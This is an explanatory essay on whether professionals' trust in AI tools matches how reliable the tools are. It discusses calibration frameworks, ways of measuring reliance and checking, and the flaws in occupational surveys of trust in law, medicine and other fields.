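# Does professionals' trust in AI match how reliable the tools are?

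## What does it mean for trust to match reliability?

Lawyers, doctors, translators and artists increasingly work with artificial intelligence (AI) tools, and they disagree sharply about how far to trust them. Researchers who study trust in automation call the fit between trust and capability *calibration*, and they count both too much trust and too little as harmful errors. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) dates the first study centred on trust in automation to 1987.

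In law, for example, only 22.1% of more than 200 leaders of in-house legal departments and law firms reported high trust in the output of AI tools in a survey by the legal-services company Factor, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Legal AI Access at 83%, But Trust Issues Remain* (2026). A few months earlier, in Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), four AI products had scored between 74% and 78% on 200 questions in US legal research, while a group of lawyers scored 69%. The Vals AI test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a standard for scoring answers, used to compare systems. The lawyers' 69% is its human baseline, meaning the score of human professionals on the same tasks under stated conditions. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI, but they could not get follow-up questions answered.

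The two figures do not show that lawyers trust AI too little. Factor's respondents judged whatever tools their own teams use, while Vals AI tested ChatGPT and three specialist legal products. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were all missing. The test also did not cover contract review, the most common use of AI in the survey. And a tool can score higher than the lawyers and still give many wrong answers. A lawyer who knew that a tool scored 78 out of 100, and who had to sign whatever went to court, could decline to report "high trust" without misjudging the tool. To show that she trusts it too little, we would need to compare how often she thinks it gets a particular task right with how often it does.

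### Trust, reliance and reliability

The question is difficult partly because people use the word "trust" for a belief about a machine, a feeling towards it and the act of using it. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that later work still builds on, Lee and See separated these meanings. They defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person. They used "reliance" for the behaviour of acting on the tool's output. A lawyer who pastes a tool's citation into a brief is relying on the tool, even if she doesn't trust it.

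Trust makes people more likely to rely on a tool, but other things also affect whether they use it. An operator may trust a machine and have no time to switch it on. People may also rely on AI while thinking poorly of it, as *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found in interviews with students. Students complained that AI is "terrible at math", yet turned to it at two in the morning because they had no other option. Convenience matters at work as well. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports on a February 2026 Gallup survey of US employees. Where employers provided AI tools, 88% of those who strongly agreed that the tools fitted their existing systems used AI at least a few times a week, against 55% of the rest. The number of people who use AI is therefore weak evidence of how much they trust it. In LexisNexis' *Scaling up*, a 2026 survey of 543 UK legal professionals, adoption had reached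 94% while worry about inaccurate output was, if anything, rising.

A tool's reliability is how often a particular version of it does a particular task acceptably. In this sense, "AI" in general has no reliability, and ChatGPT's can be stated only for a specific version and task.

Overtrust means believing a tool is more reliable than it is on the task at hand, and undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", means believing it is less reliable. In one of their examples of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In an example of undertrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so gave up their potential benefits.

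Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* treats it as a form of inappropriate reliance. It can occur with or without overtrust. For example, a tired radiologist who has only modest trust in her software may still accept its result over what she can see on the scan.

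Trust can also match reliability by luck. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) imagine a user who trusts a model because its interface looks polished. Well-funded products tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so the user may well be right. But if the developer put a worse model behind the same interface, the user would trust it just as much. They call such trust unwarranted, because trust is warranted only if a change in the tool's capability would change it. This matters for professionals whose tools get new models every few months, since there is no particular reason to expect trust that matched last year's version by luck to match this year's.

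### Classifiers and language models

Lee and See had autopilots and process controllers in mind. A diagnostic classifier, such as a program that looks for tumours on scans, is fairly similar. It takes in a case and returns one of a fixed list of labels, or a probability for each. Once doctors have established the diagnosis, they can check whether the label was right, so they can measure reliability largely by counting missed tumours and false alarms.

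Developers train a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, on an enormous body of writing to predict the next fragment of text. The model generates an answer by making that prediction repeatedly, not by choosing from a fixed list of outputs. A memo may contain forty correct sentences and one false one, and the false one reads as smoothly as the rest. Fluent output that is false or unsupported is called hallucination. The standard legal example is a citation to a court case that does not exist.

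A reviewer can look up an invented case because it appears in the text. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's court rules on AI, points out that a missing precedent leaves no trace, so the reviewer can find it only by redoing the research. Williams contrasts generated documents with the output of older software that sorts a closed set of files into relevant and irrelevant, where one can calculate the share of relevant files found, and concludes that statistical methods do not apply to generated documents. That conclusion seems too strong. Nobody can sample from all possible memos, but one can draw a sample of questions, ask experts to judge the answers and report the scores, as Vals AI did. The result takes more work to obtain than the error rate of sorting software, and it depends on what the experts agree to call acceptable.

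### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See described several ways in which trust can match or fail to match a tool's reliability. For example, an AI legal assistant might produce acceptable summaries 95% of the time but acceptable citations only 55% of the time (the numbers are invented).

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and a tool's capabilities. Suppose about 55 in 100 of a tool's citations are good. A lawyer who expects that rate is well calibrated on citations, and one who expects 90 overtrusts the tool on them. If the tool's summaries are usually good, a lawyer who stops using them after a single bad one undertrusts it. Lee and See show this on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below.

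Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Suppose an update raises the assistant's good citations from 55 to 85 in 100, but the lawyer's estimate rises only from 55 to 60. This is poor resolution, because trust changed little when the tool improved a lot. The lawyer was well calibrated before the update and now undertrusts the tool.

Trust is specific when it distinguishes one function or occasion from another. A lawyer might think the assistant is right about 75 times in 100, whatever she asks it to do. If she asks for as many citations as summaries, her overall figure is correct. Yet she overtrusts the citations by 20 points and undertrusts the summaries by 20, so she is likely to waste effort checking summaries and miss bad citations. She lacks functional specificity, which is trust that reflects the capabilities of each function. Temporal specificity is trust that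 reflects how reliable the tool is on each occasion. The assistant's citations may be worse than usual on a statute that the legislature amended last month, and a lawyer whose trust has temporal specificity becomes warier for that question without changing her general view.

Some professionals trust AI for some tasks but not others. O'Brien and Sanders (2026), in *‘I don’t need help’*, quote an employment lawyer in Louisiana who uses ChatGPT to make her letters more diplomatic but has found AI prone to hallucination in legal research, even in products built for lawyers. Her trust is specific to the task, but whether it is also calibrated depends on how well the tools she tried perform on each task. The American Bar Association likewise advised in 2024 that the right amount of checking depends on the tool and the specific task, which Williams reads as a call for functional specificity.

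Apparent undertrust is sometimes a failure to tell which of a tool's outputs to trust. Wong and colleagues classify clinicians' response to medication alerts as undertrust. Hospital software gives so many needless warnings that clinicians tire of them and override many. But if most of the warnings are needless, clinicians are right to have a low opinion of the average one, and their problem is that they cannot pick out the few that matter.

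### Why a profession has no single level of trust

"Lawyers distrust AI" is therefore too broad a claim to compare with how reliable the tools are. In Ironclad's *State of AI in Legal* (2026), a survey of 822 legal professionals by a company that sells contract software, 92% said that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks. That could be consistent with Factor's much lower 22.1%, because a lawyer may find the tools useful and still check everything they produce.

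Lawyers respond to differences between tools. In a survey by LexisNexis, 81% felt more comfortable with AI grounded in trustworthy legal sources, a kind of product LexisNexis sells. Attitudes also vary by task. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) compares how much US workers would like AI to take over each of 844 occupational tasks, and finds that they want this for some tasks and resist it for others. Wanting to hand over a task is different from trusting the tool with it, but an average over a whole occupation would hide variation in both. Members of a profession also differ in how they learn. Lee and See cite several studies in which some people's trust changed considerably as the machine's capability changed, while other people's hardly changed.

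Much research still measures trust with one general question or scale. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) argues that a trust score alone, high or low, cannot show whether trust is calibrated, because calibration is a relation between trust and capability that changes as people gain experience.

### Doubts about accuracy and other objections

Professionals also object to AI for reasons unrelated to how often it is right. A translator may think machine output is quite good but resent being paid less to correct it than she used to earn for translating. A doctor may ask who will be responsible for the software's mistakes. A lawyer may refuse to put a client's file on an outside company's server, and an illustrator may object that developers trained an image generator on her pictures without asking. Some people value doing the work themselves. A contract administrator in Maryland told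 O'Brien and Sanders that she makes her own PowerPoint slides because "it took me time to hone up my skill."

If the translator believed that the software mistranslates one sentence in five, a test could show whether she was right, but no accuracy test can settle whether her pay is fair. Measurement helps a little more with liability and confidentiality. An error rate bears on how often somebody will have to answer for a mistake, though it doesn't determine who ought to pay. An auditor could count data leaks, but a leak is a different failure from a wrong answer. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust in AI is always trust that it will do something in particular. A lawyer, for example, can trust a tool to summarise a file correctly without trusting it to keep the file secret.

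The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* summarises an experiment by Simon Friis and James Riley that tried to separate resistance based on performance from resistance based on principle. They asked 2,357 US adults to rate samples from a list of 940 occupations twice, first with AI as it is and then imagining AI that does the job better and more cheaply than people. Support for automation rose from 30% to 58% of occupations, but resistance did not change for clergy, childcare workers and therapists. Friis and Riley infer that most resistance depends on perceived capability. However, 42% of occupations still lacked support in the second case, so a good deal of the resistance either had other grounds or needed more than a hypothetical to shift it. The respondents were also members of the public, mostly rating other people's jobs, whereas professionals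 judging their own work have income and standing at stake.

In the Gallup survey, among employees who do not use the AI tools their employer provides, 46% preferred to keep working as they do now, 43% cited privacy and security, 43% were ethically opposed to using AI, and 39% did not believe that AI could assist with their work. These figures add up to well over 100%, so many people gave more than one reason. Only the last reason concerns AI's performance, and some of the employees who gave it may have meant that their job has no tasks for AI, which they could believe while still thinking AI is accurate.

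A single answer to a question about trust can reflect several judgments without the respondent being confused. Lee and See argue that trust in a machine depends on its performance, how it works, and its purpose, which includes what its designers intended. An illustrator who distrusts an image generator because of how its developer behaved is using the word in an ordinary sense. Her distrust is not a prediction about the quality of the next picture, so a benchmark cannot show that it is excessive.

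Even a doubt about a tool's performance can only be checked against a right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, describe a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The tool recommends the shorter path, which has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures her head. The advice was correct about the length, but that settles very little about whether she decided well. Benk and Sokol accept calibration as useful where the options and outcomes are known, but think researchers misapply it where the goals themselves are unsettled. It suits the question of what a court held in a given case much better than the question of whether the client should settle. Where professionals disagree about what a good result would be, as they may over an illustration or a line of verse, a low opinion of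 a tool's output may simply reflect a stricter standard, so anyone who reports a reliability figure has to say whose standard it applies.

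## How can the match between trust and reliability be measured?

To compare trust with reliability, experts first agree on a standard and mark each of a tool's outputs right or wrong. Researchers can then ask people how accurate they expect the tool to be, record which outputs people accept, compare people's answers before and after the tool's advice, or calculate how much the advice should have changed their minds. These methods can produce different results for the same person.

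### Expected and measured accuracy

The simplest measure is a subtraction:

gap = expected accuracy − measured accuracy

If a doctor expects a program to read 90 out of 100 scans correctly and it reads 80 correctly, the gap between expected and actual accuracy is +10 percentage points, which is overtrust. A negative gap is undertrust.

The subtraction works only if people state their trust as a frequency. You can't subtract 80% from a rating of 5 on a seven-point trust scale, because the scale doesn't define how accurate a tool has to be to deserve a 5. Even people who state a frequency may mean something vaguer by it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* describes a study in which 418 people in the UK each saw 15 AI assessments of skin lesions and were paid a bonus for good estimates of the predictions' quality. They also rated how far they trusted each prediction and how trustworthy it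 was, and they could hardly tell the three questions apart.

In the same experiment, the set of 15 cases a participant saw explained substantially more of the variation in the results than what the researchers had told her about the tool. This is a reason for caution about small samples, because a tool that is right 80% of the time can easily get only 10 of 15 cases right. A participant who sees those 15 cases and estimates the tool's accuracy at 67% is correct about what she saw but 13 points below the tool's general accuracy. Researchers have to decide which of the two figures to compare her estimate with.

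The gap between trust and reliability is also only an average, so it doesn't measure whether reviewers can tell which outputs are wrong. A reviewer may be unable to tell even if they know the tool's accuracy exactly.

### Accepting right outputs and catching wrong ones

Suppose that a tool produces 100 outputs, of which 80 are right, and that three reviewers each decide which to accept. Reviewer C decides at random. (The numbers are invented.)

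| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 80 | 60 | 78 | 64 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 20 | 4 | 14 | 16 |
| Acceptance rate for right outputs | 75% | 97.5% | 80% |
| Catch rate for wrong outputs | 80% | 30% | 20% |
| All outputs accepted | 64 | 92 | 80 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 84 | 68 |

C accepts 80% of the outputs from a tool that is right 80% of the time, but accepts 80% of the right outputs and 80% of the wrong ones, so C doesn't distinguish between them at all. A researcher who compared only C's overall acceptance rate with the tool's accuracy would miss this and call C perfectly calibrated, and would say that A relies on the tool too little and B too much. The difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs is 55 points for A, 27.5 for B and zero for C. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses a ratio for the same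 purpose, dividing how often people switch to a language model's answer when it is right by how often they switch when it is wrong. A ratio of 1 means people do no better than chance. Dividing the acceptance rates in the table the same way gives 3.75 for A, about 1.4 for B and exactly 1 for C.

C would make 80 correct decisions instead of 68 by accepting everything. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) state in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that if a person can detect no pattern in a tool's errors, she should always follow the tool when it is more accurate than she is and never when it is less accurate. Matching her acceptance rate to the tool's accuracy is a mistake in either case.

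Whether A or B is the better reviewer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If rejecting a right output does 1 unit of harm and accepting a wrong one does *k* units, A's mistakes do 20 + 4*k* units of harm and B's do 2 + 14*k*. A is therefore the better reviewer when *k* is above 1.8. If a wrong output is a bad citation in a court filing, *k* is probably far above that, so A's habit of rejecting good material does less harm than B's habit of accepting wrong outputs. B is the better reviewer if a wrong output is only a clumsy phrase in an internal email.

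Both rates can miss errors where the tool fails to flag a problem. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, imagine a program that finds 95% of lung nodules on chest X-rays. When it reports nothing for one of the other 5%, the radiologist may look less carefully, and the record will show a human oversight. They propose calling this "AI Omission Trust", meaning that someone treats the absence of an alert as reassurance. Their argument is theoretical and they have not measured the effect, but a study should still count "no findings" as an output that the doctor can accept or reject. If it records only how doctors respond to alerts, its catch rate leaves out every nodule the program missed.

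### Comparing answers before and after advice

B accepted 14 wrong outputs. Perhaps the tool talked her out of correct answers, or perhaps she would have made the same mistakes without it. To find out, Schemmer and colleagues have people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. They count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ, and calculate two rates:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person switches to right advice ÷ cases where she was wrong and the advice was right

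relative self-reliance = cases where the person keeps her right answer ÷ cases where she was right and the advice was wrong

Suppose the 100 outputs are answers to yes-or-no questions, and B had first answered them alone. Where the tool was right, B had been right 60 times and wrong 20 times. Where the tool was wrong, she had been right 10 times and wrong 10 times. After seeing the tool's answers, she switched to the right answer in 18 of the 20 cases where only the tool had been right, so her relative AI reliance is 90%. In the 10 cases where only she had been right, she kept her answer six times and the tool misled her four times, so her relative self-reliance is 60%. Her catch rate of 30% looked low because it included the ten errors that she shared with the tool and had no means of spotting.

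Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on about 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. People who received plain advice switched to it in 29.6% of the cases where they had been wrong and the advice was right, and kept their own answer in 71.9% of the cases where they had been right and the advice was wrong. The researchers interpret the first figure as "a severe share of under-reliance" and the second as a sign that people could recognise bad advice. The figures don't support either interpretation very well. People who kept their right answers 71.9% of the time switched to wrong advice the other 28.1%, so they switched about equally often whether the advice was right or wrong.

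It is also unclear whether the participants should have switched more often. The program was 86% accurate on its full test, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Participants were right on 55.5% of these reviews when working alone, slightly more than the 53.9% they got right with the advice. When the researchers highlighted the words behind each piece of advice, relative AI reliance rose to 38.9% and relative self-reliance hardly changed, so the measure can detect a small improvement in telling right advice from wrong.

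Researchers do not agree on which of these measures to use. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten scored only whether people ended up following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, ten used the relative measures, and two used a third scheme, based on whether the tool's influence helped or harmed. The choice of measure affects how the same behaviour is scored. If a person starts with a wrong answer, receives the same wrong answer from the tool and keeps it, the first approach counts this as over-reliance, while the relative measures leave the case out. If the person starts with a wrong answer and switches to right advice, the first two approaches count this as a success, while the third calls it "beneficial over-reliance".

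Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, does not distinguish bad decisions from bad luck. If a person knows nothing about a question and the tool is right 80% of the time, she should accept every answer. The usual definition would still count 20 cases out of 100 as over-reliance.

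Guo and colleagues propose comparing people with an ideal reasoner who sees the same case, the same advice and the same first answer, and who chooses whichever answer is more likely to be right. B and the tool disagreed on 30 questions, and she followed the tool on 22 of them. Suppose the ideal reasoner would follow it on 21 and get 87 of the 100 questions right, against B's 84. To explain the three-point difference, Guo and colleagues also calculate what the ideal reasoner would score if forced to follow the tool on 22 questions, as B did. If that score is 86, B loses one point by following the tool too often and two by following it on the wrong questions. More warnings about the tool's accuracy might recover the first point but would do little to recover the other two. To use this method, researchers have to estimate what the ideal reasoner could have known, which is much harder than counting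 acceptances.

### Belief updating and Bayes' rule

Accepting and rejecting are all-or-nothing, while a doctor may only become somewhat more worried when a program flags a scan. Researchers can ask for her probability before and after, and compare the change with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

odds after = odds before × (how often the flag appears when the disease is present ÷ how often it appears when the disease is absent)

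Suppose a doctor puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and an AI program then flags the patient. The program flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without, so its flag should multiply her odds by 4, bringing them to 1 to 1, or 50%. If she moves only to 30%, she has multiplied the odds by about 1.7 and given the flag too little weight.

That verdict assumes she knows how good the program is. If she believes it flags 63% of sick patients and 37% of healthy ones, then 1.7 is the correct multiplier, and she has misjudged the program's accuracy. The two mistakes can occur together, and *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) finds signs that people give AI advice more weight the more accurate they believe it to be. An experiment therefore has to tell people how accurate the tool is or ask them how accurate they think it is. It can also hold accuracy constant and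 change only the label, as Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich did with Danish physicians in *AI adoption by human experts* (2026).

The formula also assumes that the flag is new evidence. If the doctor's 20% estimate and the program's flag are both based on the same shadow on the X-ray, multiplying the odds by 4 counts the shadow twice, and the right answer is below 50%. A doctor whose new estimate is below 50% is therefore not always updating too little.

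### When checking pays

In surveys and interviews, professionals often say that they check everything an AI tool produces. Whether this is evidence that they think the tool is bad depends on how serious a mistake would be.

Let *q* be the probability that an output is wrong, *c* the cost of an error that gets through, *s* the catch rate when someone checks, and *k* the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected cost of errors is *q* × *c*. With a check, the reviewer pays *k* and still misses some errors, so the expected cost is *k* + (1 − *s*) × *q* × *c*. Checking is cheaper when

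*s* × *q* × *c* > *k*

or in words, when the catch rate times the error probability times the cost of an error exceeds the cost of checking. (If a caught error takes time to repair, one subtracts that time from *c*.)

A lawyer might use a research tool that is right 99% of the time. Checking an answer takes ten minutes and catches 80% of errors. An error that reaches the court takes 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes, of extra filings and repair work. Checking therefore saves an average of 0.8 × 0.01 × 6,000 = 48 minutes per answer, nearly five times as long as the check takes. It would stop saving time overall only if the tool were right about 99.8% of the time. So a lawyer who checks every answer may still believe, correctly, that 99 in 100 are fine. If she uses the same tool for notes, where a mistake takes an hour to fix, checking saves an average of only about half a minute per answer, much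 less than the ten minutes it takes.

Under this rule, a reviewer who catches only 10% of errors has reason to skip the ten-minute check, because it saves her only six minutes. Someone who accepts everything without checking may trust the tool too much, or may know that she wouldn't spot the errors.

The catch rate also depends on how long people look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of having found an error rises quickly at first and then levels off. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with if it escapes. Checking then saves time on average at any error rate above about 0.85%, so even a 99% accurate tool is worth checking. In this model, the best check lasts less than a minute for that tool and about 16 minutes for an 80% accurate one. If an escaped error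 takes 6,000 minutes to deal with, the best check of the 99% accurate tool lasts about 12 minutes. A lawyer who spent an hour on each answer under these assumptions would be checking for too long, but she might be misjudging how much time an escaped error takes or how fast she finds errors, rather than the tool's reliability.

A person who is unsure about a tool has another reason to check too much rather than too little. In the 600-minute example, someone who underestimates a frequently wrong tool's error rate tenfold loses 33.5 minutes per task, including the time later lost to its errors, while someone who overestimates it tenfold loses seven. People also learn a tool's error rate by checking its work. Lijo calculates that a worker would need to check 352 drafts without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%. A careful professional will therefore check a new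 tool heavily for a long time, even if it turns out to be excellent.

The same arithmetic applies to the decision not to use a tool. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) compares the effort of doing a task oneself with the effort of using the tool, checking its output and redoing what fails. If a memo takes an hour to write, and the AI version takes five minutes to request and 58 to check properly, the lawyer should write it herself, however accurate the tool is. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, predicts that tools will be worth using where checking takes much less work than producing, as in extracting fields from documents, but not where checking takes nearly as much work as deciding. Low use in work that relies heavily on judgement is therefore weak evidence that professionals trust the tools too little.

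### What a fair comparison needs

A figure for trust can be compared with a figure for reliability only if both concern the same task and the same version of the tool at about the same date. Factor's survey and Vals AI's test did not meet these conditions. Survey wording also makes the comparison harder.

Trust and reliability must also be measured on cases from the same population. Suppose a program flags 90% of patients with a disease and 10% of those without it. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, 90% of its flags are right. In general screening, where one person in 100 has it, only about 8% are. A specialist who trusts the flags and a family doctor who doesn't may both be well calibrated. Experiments often use artificial mixtures of cases. In the hotel-review study's mixture, for example, an 86% accurate program was right only half the time. Results from such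 mixtures don't apply to ordinary work.

The choice of participants matters as much as the choice of cases. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used simulated AI rather than a working system. Such experiments can show that people in general find it hard to tell right advice from wrong, but not how often a radiologist will catch an AI's wrong reading, because radiologists have knowledge that crowd workers lack.

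Finally, the comparison needs a human baseline. If 20% of a tool's drafts contain errors, whether that is bad depends on how often professionals make errors alone, with the same time and materials, and on how many errors remain after the drafts are checked. Lijo recommends an audit of finished work done with and without the tool, by people who don't know which is which. If lawyers working alone leave errors in 10 memos out of 100, and lawyers who check AI drafts leave them in 8, the 20% error rate is no reason to avoid the tool, though it could still be a good reason to distrust an unchecked draft.

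### How a measure can create its result

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRIDIT*, built a prototype chatbot that keeps a running score for a user's trust and another for the system's trustworthiness, both between 0 and 1. The system subtracts the trustworthiness score from the trust score. It reports overtrust if the result is above a small threshold, between 0.06 and 0.08 depending on the task, and undertrust if the result is below the negative of that threshold. Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks.

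All 15 sessions began in undertrust, before the participants had typed anything. The machine's score started at 0.925, the underlying model's result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The human scores came from a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 7, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1, and they ranged from 0.540 to 0.746. Yet the participants were fairly well disposed towards the chatbot, and their intention to trust it averaged 5.0 out of 7. To start as "well calibrated", a participant would have needed an average answer of about 6.1 or more. If the researchers had started the machine at 0.45, the same answers would have put all 15 participants in overtrust at the start.

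Ding and colleagues acknowledge that an exam score measures general ability, not how well the model handles these hiring or legal tasks, and that they have not shown that questionnaire answers and exam scores are on the same scale. They recommend starting from evidence about the kind of task at hand, or withholding a verdict until there is enough evidence.

The timing of the scoring produced a second artefact. When an observer planted a flaw in a response, they lowered the machine's score before the participant had seen the flaw. In one legal session, this produced the session's largest overtrust reading, 0.384, before the participant could react. The participant's trust fell at the next step.

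With only 15 users, the study provides little evidence about how people trust chatbots, and a larger sample would not make its arithmetic sounder. Anyone who subtracted a benchmark score from Factor's 22.1% would make the same mistake, and the size of the gap would depend mostly on the choice of benchmark and the wording of the question.

### Is there a correct amount of trust?

Some critics think better measurement will not help, because there is no correct amount of trust to measure against. In *Between map and maze*, Piehl, Janssen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 82 papers on trust in healthcare AI. They argue that "overtrust" and "undertrust" imply a universal standard for how much people should trust AI, and that the papers do not say who sets it. They also doubt that trustworthiness is a stable property of a system, independent of people's social judgments about it, and cite writers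 who regard some distrust as healthy.

One reply is that the standard need not be universal. Schemmer and colleagues propose setting it separately for each task, and Guo and colleagues define their ideal reasoner to account for the gains and losses from each decision. A hospital can require a high detection rate for tumours and accept a low one for typing errors without claiming that either rate is right for everyone.

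This reply works only up to a point, because setting the standard by task leaves open whose weighting of the errors to use. Suppose reviewers A and B are doctors reading scans. The hospital, which pays for every unnecessary second reading, may count a missed tumour as only 1.5 times as bad as an unnecessary reading. B then does better, with a weighted error total of 23 to A's 26. A patient may count a missed tumour as ten times as bad, and then A does much better, with 60 to B's 142. The hospital and the patient agree on every number in the table but disagree about which doctor relies on the tool appropriately. Lijo notes that the person harmed by a missed error is often not the person who decided how hard to look.

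Lijo's answer is to report how bad an error would have to be to change the decision, and let readers judge how bad errors are. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks is worth using if an error is less bad than losing 600 minutes. For A and B, the corresponding figure is 1.8. This seems the right response to the worry about who decides, since it separates what researchers can measure from what hospitals and patients have to argue about.

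It does not answer the objection of Benk and Sokol, who extend their doubts about unsettled goals to the framework of Guo and colleagues. They add that AI advice can change what a person believes or wants, and therefore the standard by which she judges the advice. For example, a client might ask an AI tool whether to contest a will. At first she cares about the money, but after a long exchange she cares more about peace with her brother. Even if she had stated at the start how bad each possible error would be, we could not use her answer to determine whether she trusted the tool too much.

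But the claim that trustworthiness has no stable existence fails for much professional work. Whether a cited case exists, for example, does not depend on anyone's goals or on the social setting in which a lawyer reads the citation. A lawyer's belief about how often a tool invents cases can therefore be checked against the actual rate.

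## What can an occupational survey show about trust?

Most surveys of professionals record how often respondents use AI, how they feel about it, or whether they say they trust it. Legal surveys include questions about "high trust" or about benefits and risks, and the American Medical Association asks doctors about enthusiasm and concern. Hardly any surveys include a question about how often a tool is right, so the results usually provide no estimate to compare with a benchmark score.

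Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers and accountants, surveyed 1,816 people in law, tax, audit, accounting, compliance, risk and global trade across 62 countries in March and April 2026. According to its *Future of Professionals Report 2026*, 74% use AI several times a week and 44% several times a day. These figures don't measure the tools' accuracy, since people may use even a poor tool often if they can check its answers in seconds. The survey also found that 94% think AI must ground its output in authoritative content, but this doesn't show whether they think the tools do so.

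Thomson Reuters' *The AI value gap* also reports, under the comment "Adoption has outrun trust," that 91% of professionals feel some gap between what they expected from AI and what they are getting. But professionals can be disappointed with AI without distrusting it. An accountant may find the answers correct and be disappointed that she still works late. The gap also depends on what each person expected. A lawyer who expected 95 good summaries in 100 and gets 90 has a gap, while one who expected 50 and gets 70 has none, although the first lawyer has the better tool.

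Questions about worry and confidence have similar problems. In an August 2026 survey with the broadcaster CNBC, SurveyMonkey (2026) found that 26% of people who use AI at work at least weekly hesitate over its "lack of accuracy or usefulness". That answer combines people who think AI is inaccurate with people who think it is accurate but doesn't help in their job. Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) describes a survey of 2,037 US workers by the software company WalkMe, in which 90% felt confident using AI but only 24.6% said it works on the first try. Most of them seem to have been confident in their own skill with an unreliable tool.

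### How wording changes the result

Several companies have asked workers whether they check AI output. Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder, surveyed 1,012 employed US adults through the online platform Pollfish in December 2025. Its *AI Oversight Gap Report* states that 35% of workers rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it, and labels this finding "Too much trust in AI-generated content". CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) put the finding in its headline.

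The detailed answers are less alarming than the 35% figure. Some 40% of respondents review output every time, 25% most of the time, and 17% only when something seems off, while 18% usually trust it as it is. The 35% appears to combine the last two groups, but workers who review a draft when something seems off have presumably read enough of it to notice.

It is also unclear who answered the question. Only 40% of the sample had ever used AI tools for work. If Resume Now asked only them, the 35% amounts to about 14% of employed adults. If it asked everyone, many respondents were describing how they would treat a tool they had never used at work. Even an exact figure for how many people rarely check AI output wouldn't show that they trust it too much, because some errors are too minor to justify checking for them.

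Researchers from the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG ran a much larger survey, of over 48,000 people in 47 countries, as Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that 66% of employees had used AI output in their work without evaluating it. That figure includes anyone who skipped the check even once. The other 34% had never skipped it, which is close to the 40% in Resume Now's survey who say they review every time, so the two surveys' answers are much more alike than their headlines suggest.

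A third wording of the question produced a higher figure. BetaNews' *Almost 40 percent of AI time savings lost to fixing low-quality output* reports a survey by the software company Workday in which 77% of daily users said they review AI-generated work at least as carefully as work done by people. People who check neither kind of work would also count toward that 77%.

Wording probably also explains much of the disagreement over whether workers turn to AI first. SurveyMonkey found in August 2026 that only 6% of AI users go to AI first when they have a task. In November, The Agile Brand Guide's *AI Is Now First Instinct for 51% of Employees* (2026) reported that result from a survey by Slingshot, a maker of work-management software. Habits are unlikely to have changed that much in three months. Findings from a single sponsor can also seem to conflict. Resume Now warned in April of too much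 trust in AI. O'Bannon's *Workplace Trust in AI* (2026) and Human Resources Director's *No AI takeover* (2026) then covered its August finding that 97% of workers put human judgement first. The findings are compatible, since a person can think about a problem first, then ask AI and paste in the answer unread.

Sponsors and journalists also choose which answers count as trust. The software company 1up headlined its survey, *The AI Trust Gap*, with the claim that only one worker in five believes AI, although the largest group of respondents was undecided.

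### Tools, respondents and sponsors

Respondents asked about "AI" have different products in mind. SHRM's *Navigating AI in the Workplace*, a survey of 5,875 US workers by an association of human-resources professionals, found that the tools employers approve most often are ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. In the Thomson Reuters survey, 41% of those who use AI at work had no access to tools built for professional work. An average over such a sample mixes opinions of free chatbots with those of specialist research products.

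Comparisons over time have the same weakness. The Melbourne researchers had surveyed 17 of their countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. By the later survey, employees' use of AI at work had risen from 54% to 67% while trust had tended to fall, and the researchers suggest that people now have a "more realistic" view. They may be right, but the two groups were judging different systems, and neither survey measured how reliable those systems were. The surveys therefore can't show whether trust moved closer to the tools' actual reliability or further from it.

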